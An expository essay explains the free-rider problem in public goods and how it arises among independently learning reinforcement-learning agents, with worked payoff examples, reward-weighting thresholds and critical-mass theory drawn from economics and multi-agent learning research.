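# The free-rider problem among reinforcement-learning agents that want the same public good

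## Public goods, free riding and agents that learn from reward

The free-rider problem arises when a group would do better if its members jointly supplied some good, but each member does better by leaving the supply to the others. Economists, political scientists and philosophers have analyzed it among people, firms and states. It also occurs among artificial agents that learn by trial and error, each from its own rewards, when they all depend on something that some of them have to plant, clean or pay for. Such agents can all prefer the same outcome and still fail to bring it about.

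A public good is something all members of a group can enjoy whether or not they helped to supply it. Textbooks describe it as non-excludable, meaning that once it exists nobody can feasibly keep any member from enjoying it, and non-rival, meaning that one member's enjoyment does not reduce what is left for the rest. Street lighting, lighthouses, national defence and clean air are almost fully non-excludable and non-rival. People free ride when they benefit from a public good but leave others to supply it because doing so is to their advantage. *The Free Rider Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, points out that supplying a good can mean restraint as well as work. A factory that limits its pollution contributes to clean air much as a volunteer soldier contributes to defence.

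Most real goods have the two properties only to a degree, or have one without the other. It is hard to keep boats from fishing the open sea, but a fish that one boat catches is gone for the others. A theatre can turn away people without tickets, but one more spectator takes nothing away from the others. A good can also be public for one group and private for another. Olson (1965), in *The Logic of Collective Action*, gave the example of a parade, which is public for people in the tall buildings along the route and private for people who can see it only by buying a seat in the stands. Artificial environments are mixed cases too. Köster, McKee and colleagues (2020), in *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences*, trained 24 agents in a field where berries ripen faster when more of them share a colour. Faster ripening helps everyone who harvests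 there, but two agents cannot eat the same berry, so the good is "not entirely pure".

Exclusion matters more than rivalry for free riding, and Olson defined public goods by exclusion alone. If nobody can withhold the good, agents can have it without contributing.

David Hume described the free-rider problem around 1740, long before it had that name. He observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a shared meadow, but a thousand cannot, because each will look for an excuse to leave the trouble and expense to the rest. Desmarais-Tremblay's *Musgrave, Samuelson, and the crystallization of the standard rationale for public goods* traces the modern terms. Richard Musgrave argued in a 1939 footnote that when many people fund a service, one of them can pay less without noticeably changing it, but if everybody does so, the service shrinks. James Buchanan introduced the term "free rider" to public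 finance in 1964, and the now standard two-property definition of public goods dates only from Musgrave's work of 1969.

### Why a common interest is not enough

Olson argued that self-interested people in a large group may not act on a common interest, although much of social science before him had assumed they would. Suppose a tariff would raise the price that every grower of a crop receives, including those who never paid dues to the lobby for it. In a large group, one farmer's dues will almost certainly not decide whether the tariff passes. He would lose the money for certain and get the same benefit, or none, whether he paid or not, so he keeps it. The other farmers do the same, and there is no lobby unless someone can compel payment or attach a separate private reward to it.

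Olson held that the free-rider problem persists "even when there is unanimous agreement in a group about the common good" and about how to achieve it. His model was the competitive market, where all the firms in an industry want a high price, but each gains by selling another unit as long as the price exceeds the cost of making it. They all expand, the price drops, and if demand responds little to price, they all earn less. A firm that foresaw this and held back would earn even less, because the price would fall anyway and it would have less to sell.

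Olson thought that fear of prompting others to stop would keep a sensible member contributing only where somebody would notice if that member stopped. In a large organisation, the loss of one contributor does not perceptibly raise the burden on any other, so no one changes plans because of it. His evidence from politics was that no major state in modern history has managed to support itself through voluntary contributions, even though states can draw on patriotism, shared culture and often a powerful ideology.

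Group size therefore matters a great deal. In a later dictionary entry, *collective action*, Olson (2008) explained that a member who acts alone for the group gets a tenth of the benefit if there are ten identical members, and a millionth if there are a million. Two large firms, by contrast, affect each other so visibly that they have reason to bargain, and they may continue until they reach the best outcome for both. Olson was more guarded about small groups in the 1965 book, where he accepted that they could take some voluntary action but thought it would usually stop short of the level that would be best for the group.

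Olson's readers turned this into what the political scientist Elinor Ostrom called the "zero contribution thesis", that no self-interested person would contribute to a public good. That is too strong as a prediction about people. Players in laboratory games usually contribute part of their money, and although contributions tend to fall over repeated rounds, they seldom reach zero. People contribute more because they care about what others think of them and what they think of themselves, and less because they hate being exploited by free riders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts both among the psychological forces that separate real groups from the idealised players of game theory. An agent trained from scratch on its own reward has neither unless a designer adds them, so in that respect it fits Olson's premise better than people do.

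### A game with five players

The linear public goods game reduces the problem to arithmetic. Five players start with ten tokens each. Each decides how many to put into a common pot, the organiser doubles whatever is in the pot, and all five receive equal shares of the result, including any who put in nothing. A player who contributes c tokens therefore ends with

10 − c + 0.4 × (everyone's contributions added together),

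where 0.4 is the doubling divided by five. A token in the pot is worth two tokens to the group and 0.4 of a token to the player who gave it.

If all five contribute everything, the pot holds 50, doubles to 100, and each player ends with 20. If nobody contributes, each ends with the original 10. If four contribute everything and the fifth keeps its tokens, the pot holds 40 and doubles to 80, so every player receives 16. The four contributors end with 16 each, while the free rider ends with 26 because it also kept its original 10.

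| Others who contribute all ten tokens | Fifth player contributes everything | Fifth player keeps everything |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 10 |
| 1 | 8 | 14 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 |
| 3 | 16 | 22 |
| 4 | 20 | 26 |

Keeping the tokens earns a player six more in every row, so a player that cares only about its own total has no need to guess what the others will do. But if all five keep their tokens, each ends with 10 (the top right cell), half of what each would have had if everyone had contributed. Free riding shifts value to the free rider and also reduces the group's total. With one free rider, the total is 90 instead of 100, because that player's ten tokens are not doubled. If at least three players contribute, each contributor still ends with more than the 10 they would have had if nobody had contributed.

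The pot can be multiplied by any factor greater than one and less than the number of players. With a factor below one, contributing reduces the group's total wealth, and with a factor above the number of players, each token returns more than one token to its giver, so the conflict disappears. *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used this game with learning agents that each start with one unit of utility. In its three-agent case, where the pot doubles, an agent that holds back while the other two contribute gains 4/3 of a unit, compared with 1 unit if it also contributes.

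The top right cell needs careful wording because, when nobody contributes, there is a free-rider problem but strictly no free riding, as no good has been produced for anyone to use. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls that outcome non-production and keeps "free riding" for the case in which some members supply the good, inefficiently, while others merely use it.

The linear game is also a special case. A token returns 0.4 whether it is the first in the pot or the fiftieth, so holding back is always best for each player. With many other goods, the incentive to contribute depends on how much of the good already exists. A resident of a large city may have good reason to avoid paying for a police service that millions already fund, but may also have good reason to join a neighbourhood patrol if there were no police. Some goods also have a start-up problem, in which early effort is likely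 to be wasted because too few others contribute.

### Agents that learn from reward

A player in the five-player game chooses once, knowing the options and their payoffs, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent chooses repeatedly and starts without that knowledge. At each step, it observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward, and a run often has thousands of steps. The agent's policy is the learned rule that uses what it observes to assign a probability to each action. Training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward and lowers the probability of those that led to less. In the work of Köster and colleagues, the agents learned from past experience by gradually adjusting stored estimates of how much reward actions bring. They were not given the rules of the environment and did not plan ahead from a model of it.

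Actions have delayed effects, so the agent needs a way to weigh reward now against reward later. It usually does this with a discount factor, γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. A reward one step ahead counts γ times as much as a reward now, a reward two steps ahead γ² times as much, and so on. The weights 1 + γ + γ² + … add up to 1/(1−γ), which gives the agent's effective horizon, or roughly how many future steps count. The horizon is ten steps with γ = 0.9 and a hundred with γ = 0.99. The weights shrink gradually, with no cutoff at the horizon, so at γ = 0.99 a reward a hundred steps away still carries a little over a third of its full weight.

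Discounting matters a great deal for public goods because an agent usually has to give up reward before it benefits. Suppose an agent gives up one unit of reward now to plant something that will bring it an extra 0.02 on every later step. Those later gains are worth 1.98 today if γ = 0.99, so planting is worthwhile, but only 0.18 if γ = 0.9, so it isn't. An agent can therefore decline to contribute because it discounts future reward heavily, even when there is no other agent to free-ride on.

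When the plant benefits five agents, the planter faces the same problem as in the five-player game, except that the rewards are spread over time. If each agent receives 0.005 per step, again with γ = 0.99, the planter gains about 0.5, half of what it lost by planting, while the five together gain about 2.5.

### Several learners in one environment

The standard model for several agents acting over time is the Markov game. At each step the environment is in some state, for example the position of every agent and the colour of every berry, and all agents act at once. The state and their joint actions determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and actions. In many versions, including the berry field, each agent sees only part of the state.

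Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar (2026), in *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games*, locate the difficulty in the combination of two features. In a one-off game an action affects only the payoffs at hand, whereas here it also changes the situations in which the agents will meet later. And a lone learner has a best policy for its environment, whereas here the worth of any policy depends on the policies the others are following. What agent i tries to make as large as possible is its expected discounted return:

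Vᵢ = E[ rᵢ(s₀, a₀) + γ rᵢ(s₁, a₁) + γ² rᵢ(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ lists all the agents' actions at that step, and rᵢ is the reward that agent i alone receives and learns to maximise. E is the average over chance in the environment and in the agents' choices. The value of a state, for given policies, is the whole expression computed from that state onward. The same expression is used for small neural networks in grid worlds and for language models. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025), each agent maximises it separately, and *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) defines a player's return in the same way.

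The expression inside the brackets includes every agent's actions but only agent i's rewards. If agent i plants a berry bush and the other agents eat from it, their meals add nothing directly to Vᵢ. Those meals can affect Vᵢ only by changing what the other agents do next in a way that affects agent i's own rewards.

The most common way to train such agents is independent learning, in which each agent learns only from its own observations and rewards. In the strict form that Yorulmaz and colleagues study, the agents cannot see one another's policies, rewards or value estimates, and they cannot communicate while learning. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that this environment keeps changing, because the others are changing their policies too. To an agent, a neighbour that has learned to contribute more looks like an environment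 that has started to give higher rewards. Olson's two firms could negotiate the best joint outcome, but independent learners can reach something like a deal only if their actions happen to reward one another for contributing and punish one another for free riding.

This can happen even when the agents don't disagree. They can have a shared goal, meaning an outcome they all rank first, while each receives its own reward and bears its own costs. This differs from a common reward, where every agent receives the same signal with the costs included, which fails in different ways. Köster and colleagues ran a version of their berry field in which all 24 agents preferred the same colour. When the field began entirely in that colour, the agents harvested as much as the environment allows. When it began as an even mix of five colours and they had to replant it themselves, they stopped too soon and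 left the good undersupplied, although a more uniform field would have fed every agent better.

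## What it means for agents to share an objective

Agents that share an objective may have a shared goal, where they want the same outcome but each receives its own reward, or a common reward, where they all receive the same one. The 24 agents that stopped replanting their berry field too soon had only a shared goal. They all preferred the same colour, but each could still gain by leaving the work to the others. In a third case, each agent maximises a weighted blend of its own reward and the group's average.

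The usual labels do not clearly separate these arrangements. In *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning*, Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023) call a game cooperative when all N agents have the same reward function (R₁ = R₂ = … = R_N), and mixed-motive when agents have individual rewards that only partly align. But they also call a game cooperative when agents have different, possibly private, rewards and the aim is to raise the average. To tell whether an agent can gain by free riding, one has to know which quantity each agent learns to maximise.

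### The group objective

Köster and colleagues gave the shared goal a formal definition. It builds on the Nash equilibrium, a set of policies, one per agent, from which no agent can raise its own expected return by changing only its own policy. A game can have many equilibria. Keeping the berry field entirely yellow is one, and keeping it entirely red is another. An agent's reward profile, g, lists what it earns for eating each colour, normally 2 for its favourite and 1 for any other. The value of an equilibrium E to agents with that profile is

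U_g(E) = Σ μ_E(s, a) · g(s, a),

where μ_E(s, a) is how often state s and joint action a occur when everyone plays their part in E, and g(s, a) is the reward for whatever the agent eats at that moment. The group objective of these agents is the set of equilibria that they rank highest:

G = { E : U_g(E) ≥ U_g(E′) for every equilibrium E′ }.

For agents that prefer yellow, this is the all-yellow field. If all 24 prefer yellow, they have a single group objective.

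The definition ranks final states but leaves out the effort of reaching them. To prove that uniform fields are equilibria, Köster and colleagues assumed that play starts in a uniform field and asked whether one agent could gain by replanting in another colour. An agent that likes the field's colour cannot, because replanting takes time and slows the ripening of the berries it wants. An agent that prefers another colour could gain only if its preference were very strong. Cooperating therefore takes no effort in a finished field, where agents only have to leave the plants alone, but in a half-finished field it means planting while others eat. Agents that agree entirely about G can still each do better by leaving the planting to someone else.

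### Wanting an outcome and wanting to pay for it

Written out, the argument that agents who want the same thing have no reason to free ride runs like this:

1. An agent free rides only if holding back leaves it better off than contributing.
2. All the agents rank the same outcome first.
3. An agent that ranks an outcome first is better off whenever it helps to bring that outcome about.
4. So no agent is better off holding back, and none free rides.

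The third premise equates wanting an outcome with wanting to contribute to it. In the five-player game, each player gains when another player adds a token to the pot and loses when it adds one of its own. All five rank a full pot first if outcomes are described only by how full the pot is. Their rankings differ once the description includes who filled it, because each player most prefers that the other four contribute while it keeps its own ten tokens.

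Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s3*, came close to testing this directly with teams of four copies of a small language model. Each agent received a private number and could message the others, and the team succeeded if any agent submitted all four numbers in ascending order. In one version all four agents earned a reward when any of them submitted a correct list, while in the other each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list. Every agent's chances were best if everyone posted their numbers, but with individual rewards an agent gained nothing by posting its own. After training, teams with the common reward succeeded on 93% of new problems and teams with individual rewards on 13%. The agents with individual rewards increasingly read their teammates' messages before posting, and many never posted. Jha and colleagues compare this to a public goods game.

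The gap is large, but it comes from one training run per condition, and all four agents shared one set of weights, so they were not independent learners. The training method also made individual rewards slightly competitive, because it scored each agent against the average of 32 agents working on the same problem. That average included the agent's teammates, so helping a teammate raised the score the helper was compared with.

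In a second task, the agents searched a maze of rooms for an exit, and individual rewards worked about as well as the common reward. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can find the exit alone, so the task contains no conflict. That explanation seems incomplete. Only the agent that reached the exit earned the individual reward, so an agent that reported useful information could help a teammate earn it instead. The agents may also have kept sharing because the researchers had first trained them on demonstrations of sharing.

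### When every agent receives the same reward

When agents receive a common reward, each one gains by contributing whenever the contribution is a net gain for the team, because the team's reward is its own. Suppose the organiser of the five-player game gives every player the group's average reward. A player who puts a token in the pot loses a net 0.6 before averaging, and the other four gain 0.4 each, so the group gains 1 in total and the average rises by 0.2. Withholding the token would therefore leave every player, including the one who withheld it, 0.2 worse off.

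Garrido-Merchán (2026) proves in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that the best joint policy under a common reward is always a Nash equilibrium. If one agent could gain by departing from it, the same departure would raise the common reward, so the policy would not have been the best one.

A common-reward game can have very poor equilibria. Suppose two agents must lift a heavy object together. Both receive K if they both lift, 0 if neither does, and −P if only one does. When neither is lifting, an agent that starts alone lowers the common reward from 0 to −P, so neither has a reason to start. Although their interests are identical, they miss out on a reward of K, which can be arbitrarily large. Neither agent is free riding, because there is no good for either to enjoy and neither would gain if the other lifted alone.

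This game has a bad equilibrium, but that doesn't mean learners will usually reach it. If each agent thinks the other lifts with probability q, lifting is the better choice whenever q exceeds P/(K + 2P), which is always less than one half. Two agents that start by choosing at random would therefore tend to learn to lift.

Other games lead agents that start by choosing randomly away from the best joint action. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020) uses one called the "penalty game", which Claus and Boutilier devised in 1998. The two agents jointly choose a cell in a payoff table, and both receive the number in it. Some cells contain a value k, which is zero or negative.

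| | Second agent plays A | Second agent plays B | Second agent plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent plays A | k | 0 | 10 |
| First agent plays B | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| First agent plays C | 10 | 0 | k |

When k = −25, A and C each average −5 against a partner that still chooses at random, while B averages about 0.7. Both agents therefore drift towards B, and once they are there, the reward falls from 2 to 0 if only one of them switches. With k = 0, A and C average 3.3, so the agents no longer drift towards B. The results in *Optimistic Multi-Agent Policy Gradient* (2023) are consistent with this. At k = 0 every method scored the maximum of 250 points per episode, but at −25 and below the standard methods scored only 50. A method that gives less weight to outcomes that are worse than expected scored 250 throughout.

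Giving agents more information during training does not necessarily help. *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a related game in which the best pair of actions earns a reward of 11 and a mismatch can bring a penalty of 30. Some agents learned using a value estimate that accounted for everyone's actions, while others used estimates based only on their own. Across 50 runs per method, both kinds of agent settled on the same inferior pair of actions.

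Agents that share a reward can also look unhelpful while doing the best they can. Garrido-Merchán describes two rescuers who must each choose one of two doors, each with a private signal that is right 80% of the time. They score 10 if both pick the victim's door and −10 if both pick the empty one. If they score −20 for splitting up, following the signals earns −0.4 on average, and the best plan is to ignore them and always enter the same door, for an average of 0. If they score only −2 for splitting up, following the signals earns 5.36 on average. An observer who saw the rescuers ignore good information might blame their motives, when they are only avoiding the larger penalty. Agents can also idle because they cannot tell what their own actions contributed to the common reward. Researchers call them lazy agents, though they do not benefit from idling.

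### How much weight on the group is enough

Between own rewards and a common reward lies the mixture. Let an agent put weight λ (lambda) on the group's average payoff and 1 − λ on its own. In the linear game with N players and a pot that multiplies contributions by r, one more token changes the giver's own payoff by r/N − 1. The group gives up one token and gets r back, so its average payoff changes by (r − 1)/N. Contributing is worthwhile when

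(1 − λ)(r/N − 1) + λ(r − 1)/N > 0.

The terms in λr/N cancel, which leaves r/N − 1 + λ(N − 1)/N > 0, or

λ > (N − r)/(N − 1).

In the five-player game, where the pot doubles, the threshold is 3/4. An agent that gives the group's average 70% of the weight still contributes nothing, but at 80% it contributes everything. The other players' choices don't change this, because each token has the same effect however many are already in the pot.

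*Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (Apt and Schäfer, 2011) reached an equivalent result in a different way. It defines a game's selfishness level as the smallest fraction α of the group's total payoff that must be added to each player's own payoff to make the group's best outcome an equilibrium. For the linear game, this level is (1 − r/N)/(r − 1), or 0.6 with five players and a doubling pot. The paper's conversion formula, λ = αN/(1 + αN), turns 0.6 into 0.75.

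| Players (N) | Multiplier (r) | Return to the giver per token (r/N) | Threshold for λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

With the multiplier fixed at 2, larger groups need agents that care about almost nothing except the group, because the same doubled token is spread over more agents and less of it returns to the giver. If the good is non-rival, however, newcomers take nothing away from the others, and the multiplier grows with the group. The last two rows show that in this case the threshold falls as the group grows.

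A threshold of 0.89 also sounds more demanding than it is, because an average divides every other agent's payoff by N. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) starts from a mixture that puts the weight on the group's total rather than its average. With the same doubling pot, the threshold is then 0.375 for five players and 0.44 for ten, meaning that an agent contributes once it values another player's token at that fraction of its own. Weights from different papers are therefore comparable only after checking what each one multiplies.

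The threshold is sharp because the payoffs are linear. Apt and Schäfer found that no finite α is enough for Cournot competition, a standard model of firms that choose how much to produce. At the output that maximizes the firms' joint profit, a small increase by one firm barely reduces joint profit but raises that firm's own profit by much more. Even a small weight on its own profit therefore gives it a reason to produce more. A higher λ brings the firms closer to their joint optimum, but only λ = 1 makes that optimum an equilibrium. Many public goods have the same feature because their benefits level off as supply grows.

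Some designers train agents on a mixture of individual and shared reward. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a system of five agents that play a team video game. Its developers controlled the mixture with a setting they called "team spirit". At 0 each agent receives only its own reward, and at 1 all five receive the average. The developers ultimately wanted agents that did well at 1, but it was hard to learn which agent's behaviour had caused a good result. Reward transfers, one of the remedies for free riding, produce similar mixtures by passing part of each agent's reward to the others.

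Putting more weight on the group's reward is not always better when agents have to learn. In *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning*, Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022) trained six agents in Cleanup, a game in which apples grow only if somebody spends time cleaning a river. Agents that maximised only their own reward did worst. Agents that put 0.2 of the weight on their own reward and 0.8 on the group's average earned about 305 per episode, 33% more than the 230 earned by agents with a fully common reward. Under the common reward, four agents typically cleaned and two picked apples, while with the small weight on their own reward, two cleaned and four picked. The agents with a common reward had therefore oversupplied the public good, which is the opposite of free riding. Radke and colleagues suspect that the more agents share a reward, the harder it becomes for each to learn what its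 own actions are worth. The incentive condition for λ does not account for this problem because it assumes that every agent already knows what its actions are worth.

### Separate batteries and uncounted effort

Suppose five robots, each with its own battery, deliver parcels, and each delivery adds 2 points to a score that all five receive. If they learn only from that score, they have a common reward. A drained battery matters only because it stops a robot from delivering, which lowers every robot's reward equally. The robot with the most charge should carry the next parcel, and the robots that wait are not free riding.

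The answer changes if each robot's reward is the score minus its own battery use. A delivery that uses 3 points' worth of charge then leaves the carrier 1 point worse off, although the five robots together gain 7. Each robot therefore benefits from the delivery only if another robot makes it. If the delivery uses only 1 point's worth, the carrier still gains by making it. Individual battery use leads to free riding only when it is worth more than the contributor gains from the delivery but less than the whole group gains, here between 2 and 10 points. Giving every robot the average of the five rewards would restore a common reward, and the 3-point delivery would then be worth 1.4 points to each robot, including the carrier.

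*When Does Selfishness Align with Team Goals?* (Xu, Parisini and Malikopoulos, 2025) gives the practical example of a wireless network, where the best outcome for the network can require some devices to spend extra energy passing along other devices' data. A device that minimises its own energy use might not pass the data along, even though it depends on the network.

A team whose common reward leaves out effort costs is harder to classify, because individual agents' rewards may still include them. If no agent's reward includes them, no agent gains by saving effort, so none has a reason to free ride. The more likely problem is waste, because the agents will use any amount of energy for a tiny improvement in the score, and their owners pay for it.

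If each agent subtracts its own effort from its share of the common result, the team has at most a shared goal. *Computational Foundations for Strategic Coopetition* (2026) analyses such a team, whose members split the output equally but each bear the full burden of their own work. In a team of six, a member gets back a sixth of the value its effort creates, and each member chooses to put in less effort as the team grows.

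Jha and colleagues avoided both problems by including a penalty for effort in the shared reward. A successful team of language models lost up to a quarter of its reward, in proportion to how much of its total text allowance it had used. An agent that wrote less therefore raised its teammates' reward by exactly as much as its own. The penalty applied only when the team succeeded, because otherwise a failing team could have improved its reward by giving up early.

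However, contributing can reduce an agent's reward even when the reward formula contains no explicit penalty for it. In the berry field, agents that planted gave up berries they could have eaten in the meantime. Because each agent learned from its own meals, that loss fell on the planter alone. If all 24 agents had received the average of everyone's harvest, the loss would have counted equally against all of them, and planting would have raised the planter's reward whenever it raised the group's.

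## When another contribution stops being worth its cost

An agent that pays the whole cost of planting may still plant for a while, because the first few bushes can bring the planter itself more than they cost. Whether it continues depends on what the next unit is worth. Let b(G) be the extra reward per step that one more unit of the good brings to a single agent when the supply already stands at G. Over the agent's effective horizon this comes to roughly

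m(G) = b(G)/(1 − γ).

An agent gains by adding another unit of the public good as long as m(G) > c, where m(G) is the benefit it gets from that unit when the supply is G, and c is the reward it gives up to supply the unit. If all N agents benefit equally, the group gains as long as N × m(G) > c. If m(G) falls as the supply grows, it eventually reaches c. No agent gains by contributing beyond that level, although the group would still gain until m(G) falls to c/N.

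As an illustration, suppose that each of 24 agents gains 1 − G/100 from one more unit, and that a unit costs 0.42. At G = 50 the contributor gets back 0.50 and comes out slightly ahead. At G = 58 it gets back exactly 0.42, so nobody has a reason to add more. The group would gain 24 × 0.42, or about 10, from that same unit, and further units would be worth their cost to the group up to about G = 98. By stopping at 58 the agents give up about a sixth of the net benefit they could have had. If they split the remaining 40 units evenly, each would pay about 0.7 and gain 8.8. (A cost of 0.42 puts the stopping point where Köster and colleagues measured it in their berry field, at a dominant share of 0.58, but the example is not a model of that field.)

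A lone agent with the same rewards would also stop at 58, and it would be right to. In the group, stopping there is a free-rider problem only because the next unit would have benefited 23 other agents.

The stopping point is very sensitive to discounting. With γ = 0.99, the agents in the example have a horizon of 100 steps. Lowering γ to 0.98 halves the horizon and therefore m(G), so each agent now stops at G = 16. The best level for the group falls only from 98 to 96.5. With a horizon of 42 steps or fewer, no agent would contribute anything. Someone comparing two such runs might conclude that the agents had become more selfish, when only their discount factor had changed.

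### Why the gain shrinks as the supply grows

Each additional contribution may add less than the one before. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, imagine residents of a middle-class area phoning city hall about a pothole. The first call gives a 40% chance of a repair, the second raises it to 70%, and the next four raise it to 80%, 85%, 88% and 90%. If a resident values the repair at $30 and a call costs $1 worth of trouble, the fourth call is worth $1.50 to the person who makes it but the fifth is worth only 90 cents, so the calls stop at four. The fifth call would have been worth $90 in total to 100 such residents.

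An agent's time may also become more valuable as the good accumulates, because there is more to consume. Suppose planting a bush takes five steps and is worth 0.6 to the planter, however many bushes there already are. Planting is worthwhile in a poor field, where harvesting would bring 0.05 of reward per step and the agent gives up only 0.25. If the field is rich enough for harvesting to bring 0.15 per step, the agent would give up 0.75, which is more than the bush is worth. The agent stops planting once harvesting brings 0.12 per step, because the reward it would give up then equals the value of the bush.

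This probably matters in the berry field, because Köster and colleagues made each additional plant of a colour raise the chance of ripening by more than the one before. Agents that stop planting anyway must be giving up more to plant, or else faster ripening no longer gives them many more meals, perhaps because an agent can eat only so fast.

Finally, the remaining work may be harder to find or do. Suppose an agent checks plants at random, looking for one that does not yet have the dominant colour. If the dominant share is d, it has to check 1/(1 − d) plants on average, which is two plants at a share of 0.5, ten at 0.9 and fifty at 0.98. Oliver and colleagues note that a rising cost per unit has the same general effect as a falling benefit. This is correct as a prediction that the supply will stop short, but the two problems need different fixes. A wider field of view would help agents find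 the last few plants, but better telephones would not make a tenth call about the pothole more persuasive.

### Goods that are hard to start and goods that are hard to finish

A production function describes how much of a good, or how great a chance of getting it, a given total of contributions produces. Oliver and colleagues call it decelerating when each contribution adds less than the one before, and accelerating when each adds more. Their rule for an individual is the stopping rule in another notation. A person contributes another unit when

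P′(r) > k/V,

where r is the amount that people have already contributed, P′(r) is how much one more unit raises the chance of success, k is the cost of a unit and V is what success is worth to that person.

The main example is a neighbourhood of 1,000 homes whose school is about to close. The closure would cost each owner $20,000, or $20 million in total, and spending $100,000 on a lawyer would certainly save the school. If every dollar raised the chance of success equally, each dollar would return 20 cents to the owner who gave it and $200 to the neighbourhood as a whole. So no owner would pay, just as no player contributes in the five-player game.

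In a steeply decelerating version, the first $10,000 raises the chance of success to 90%, and the next $10,000 adds only two percentage points. An owner gets back an average of $1.80 for each dollar given towards the first $10,000, but only 4 cents for each dollar given towards the next. The fund therefore stops at $10,000, although another $10,000 would be worth $400,000 to the neighbourhood. Oliver and colleagues wrote that people do ride free on such goods, but "the ride is short", because nobody pays for the last part of the good.

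An accelerating good has the opposite problem. In a hypothetical poor area with little political influence, the first 20 calls about a pothole raise the chance of a repair to only 1%, the next 20 to 10%, and the 20 after that to 90%. The table uses the earlier assumptions for both areas: 100 residents, a repair worth $30 to each, and a cost of $1 per call.

| Area and call | Added chance of repair, per call | Worth to the caller | Worth to all 100 residents |
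|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class area, first call | 40% | $12.00 | $1,200 |
| Middle-class area, fourth call | 5% | $1.50 | $150 |
| Middle-class area, fifth call | 3% | $0.90 | $90 |
| Poor area, calls 1–20 | 0.05% | $0.015 | $1.50 |
| Poor area, calls 21–40 | 0.45% | $0.135 | $13.50 |
| Poor area, calls 41–60 | 4% | $1.20 | $120 |

The start-up problem in the poor area is that no resident gains by making any of the first forty calls, even though all sixty are worth making for the group. If forty people called anyway, each remaining caller would gain from calling, and the campaign would keep growing. Oliver and colleagues wrote that usually nobody contributes, so there is nothing to free-ride on.

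They use the term "critical mass" for the small part of a group that contributes much more than the rest. With a decelerating good, these people supply some of it and everyone else enjoys it. With an accelerating good, they contribute enough to get it started, after which others find it worthwhile to join in. For decelerating goods, the order of contributions also matters. If the most interested members go first, they do the easy, productive part of the work, and what remains is worth too little to the others. In the simulations, this order reduced total contributions by as much as 20–30% compared with letting the least interested go first.

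A person may be willing to contribute first if they expect others to follow. Oliver and colleagues describe a homeowner, Jones, who stands to lose $30,000 and could contribute $10,000. On one of their accelerating curves, his $10,000 alone raises the chance of success by 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. If he knows that it will prompt others to give the remaining $90,000, he gains $20,000. A contract that refunds everyone unless all the signatories pay has a similar effect. Without one, Jones would need more than $641,000 at stake to justify contributing. With a contract covering the full $100,000, he would need only more than $10,000 at stake.

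These calculations assume that people decide in turn and know both the production function and everything others have given. Independent learners know none of this and act simultaneously. Michael Macy's models are closer to their situation, because the people in them repeat whatever has worked for them and drop whatever has not. According to *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory* (Oliver and Marwell, 2001), a group in these models gets past the start-up problem largely by luck, when enough members happen to contribute at the same time. It then splits into permanent contributors and permanent non-contributors. Oliver and Marwell add that Macy did not compare learners with calculating actors on the same production function, so it is hard to tell how much learning affected the results. They also acknowledge that their own models lack detailed empirical support.

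Many goods have an S-shaped production function, which is nearly flat at first, then steep, then flat again. Marwell and Oliver (1993), in *The dynamics of production functions*, give the example of political demonstrations, whose chance of success depends in this way on the number of demonstrators. On such a curve, the equation P′(r) = k/V can have two solutions. Contributing becomes worthwhile at the lower one and stops being worthwhile at the upper one. A group that never gets past the lower solution supplies nothing, while a group that does will tend to settle at the upper one, which is still short of what would be best for it.

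The start-up problem can also arise when agents disagree about which good to supply. Köster and colleagues observe that an agent's early planting in the berry field may be wasted if the others plant a different colour. Agents that all prefer the same colour don't face this obstacle.

### Fear and greed

The reason an agent holds back depends on the shape of the production function. In a simple game, two agents can each make one contribution, which takes 3 from the giver's payoff. The first contribution adds *a* to what each agent gets from the good, and the second adds *b*. An agent therefore gains by contributing if *b* is more than 3 when its partner has contributed, or if *a* is more than 3 when its partner has not.

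Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, call the two reasons for holding back greed and fear. Greed is present when an agent does better by exploiting a partner who contributes than by contributing too, which here means *b* < 3. Fear is present when an agent does better if neither contributes than if it contributes alone, which means *a* < 3. As *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity* states explicitly, these words describe payoffs, not feelings.

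| First adds (*a*) | Second adds (*b*) | Both contribute | Only contributor | Free rider | Nobody contributes | Reason to hold back | Name of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Greed | Chicken |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | −1 | 2 | 0 | Fear | Stag hunt, or assurance game |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | Both | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 0 | Neither | Privileged game |

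Heckathorn (1996) worked out how such games turn into one another in *The Dynamics and Dilemmas of Collective Action*. Making the production function accelerate more sharply turns a prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game, because a half-supplied good becomes worth less and exploiting a lone contributor is no longer better than contributing too. Oliver and Marwell summarise his results as showing that decelerating functions produce chicken and that the prisoner's dilemma occupies only a fairly small part of the range of possible games. It is therefore a poor default model for public goods, although people often use it as one.

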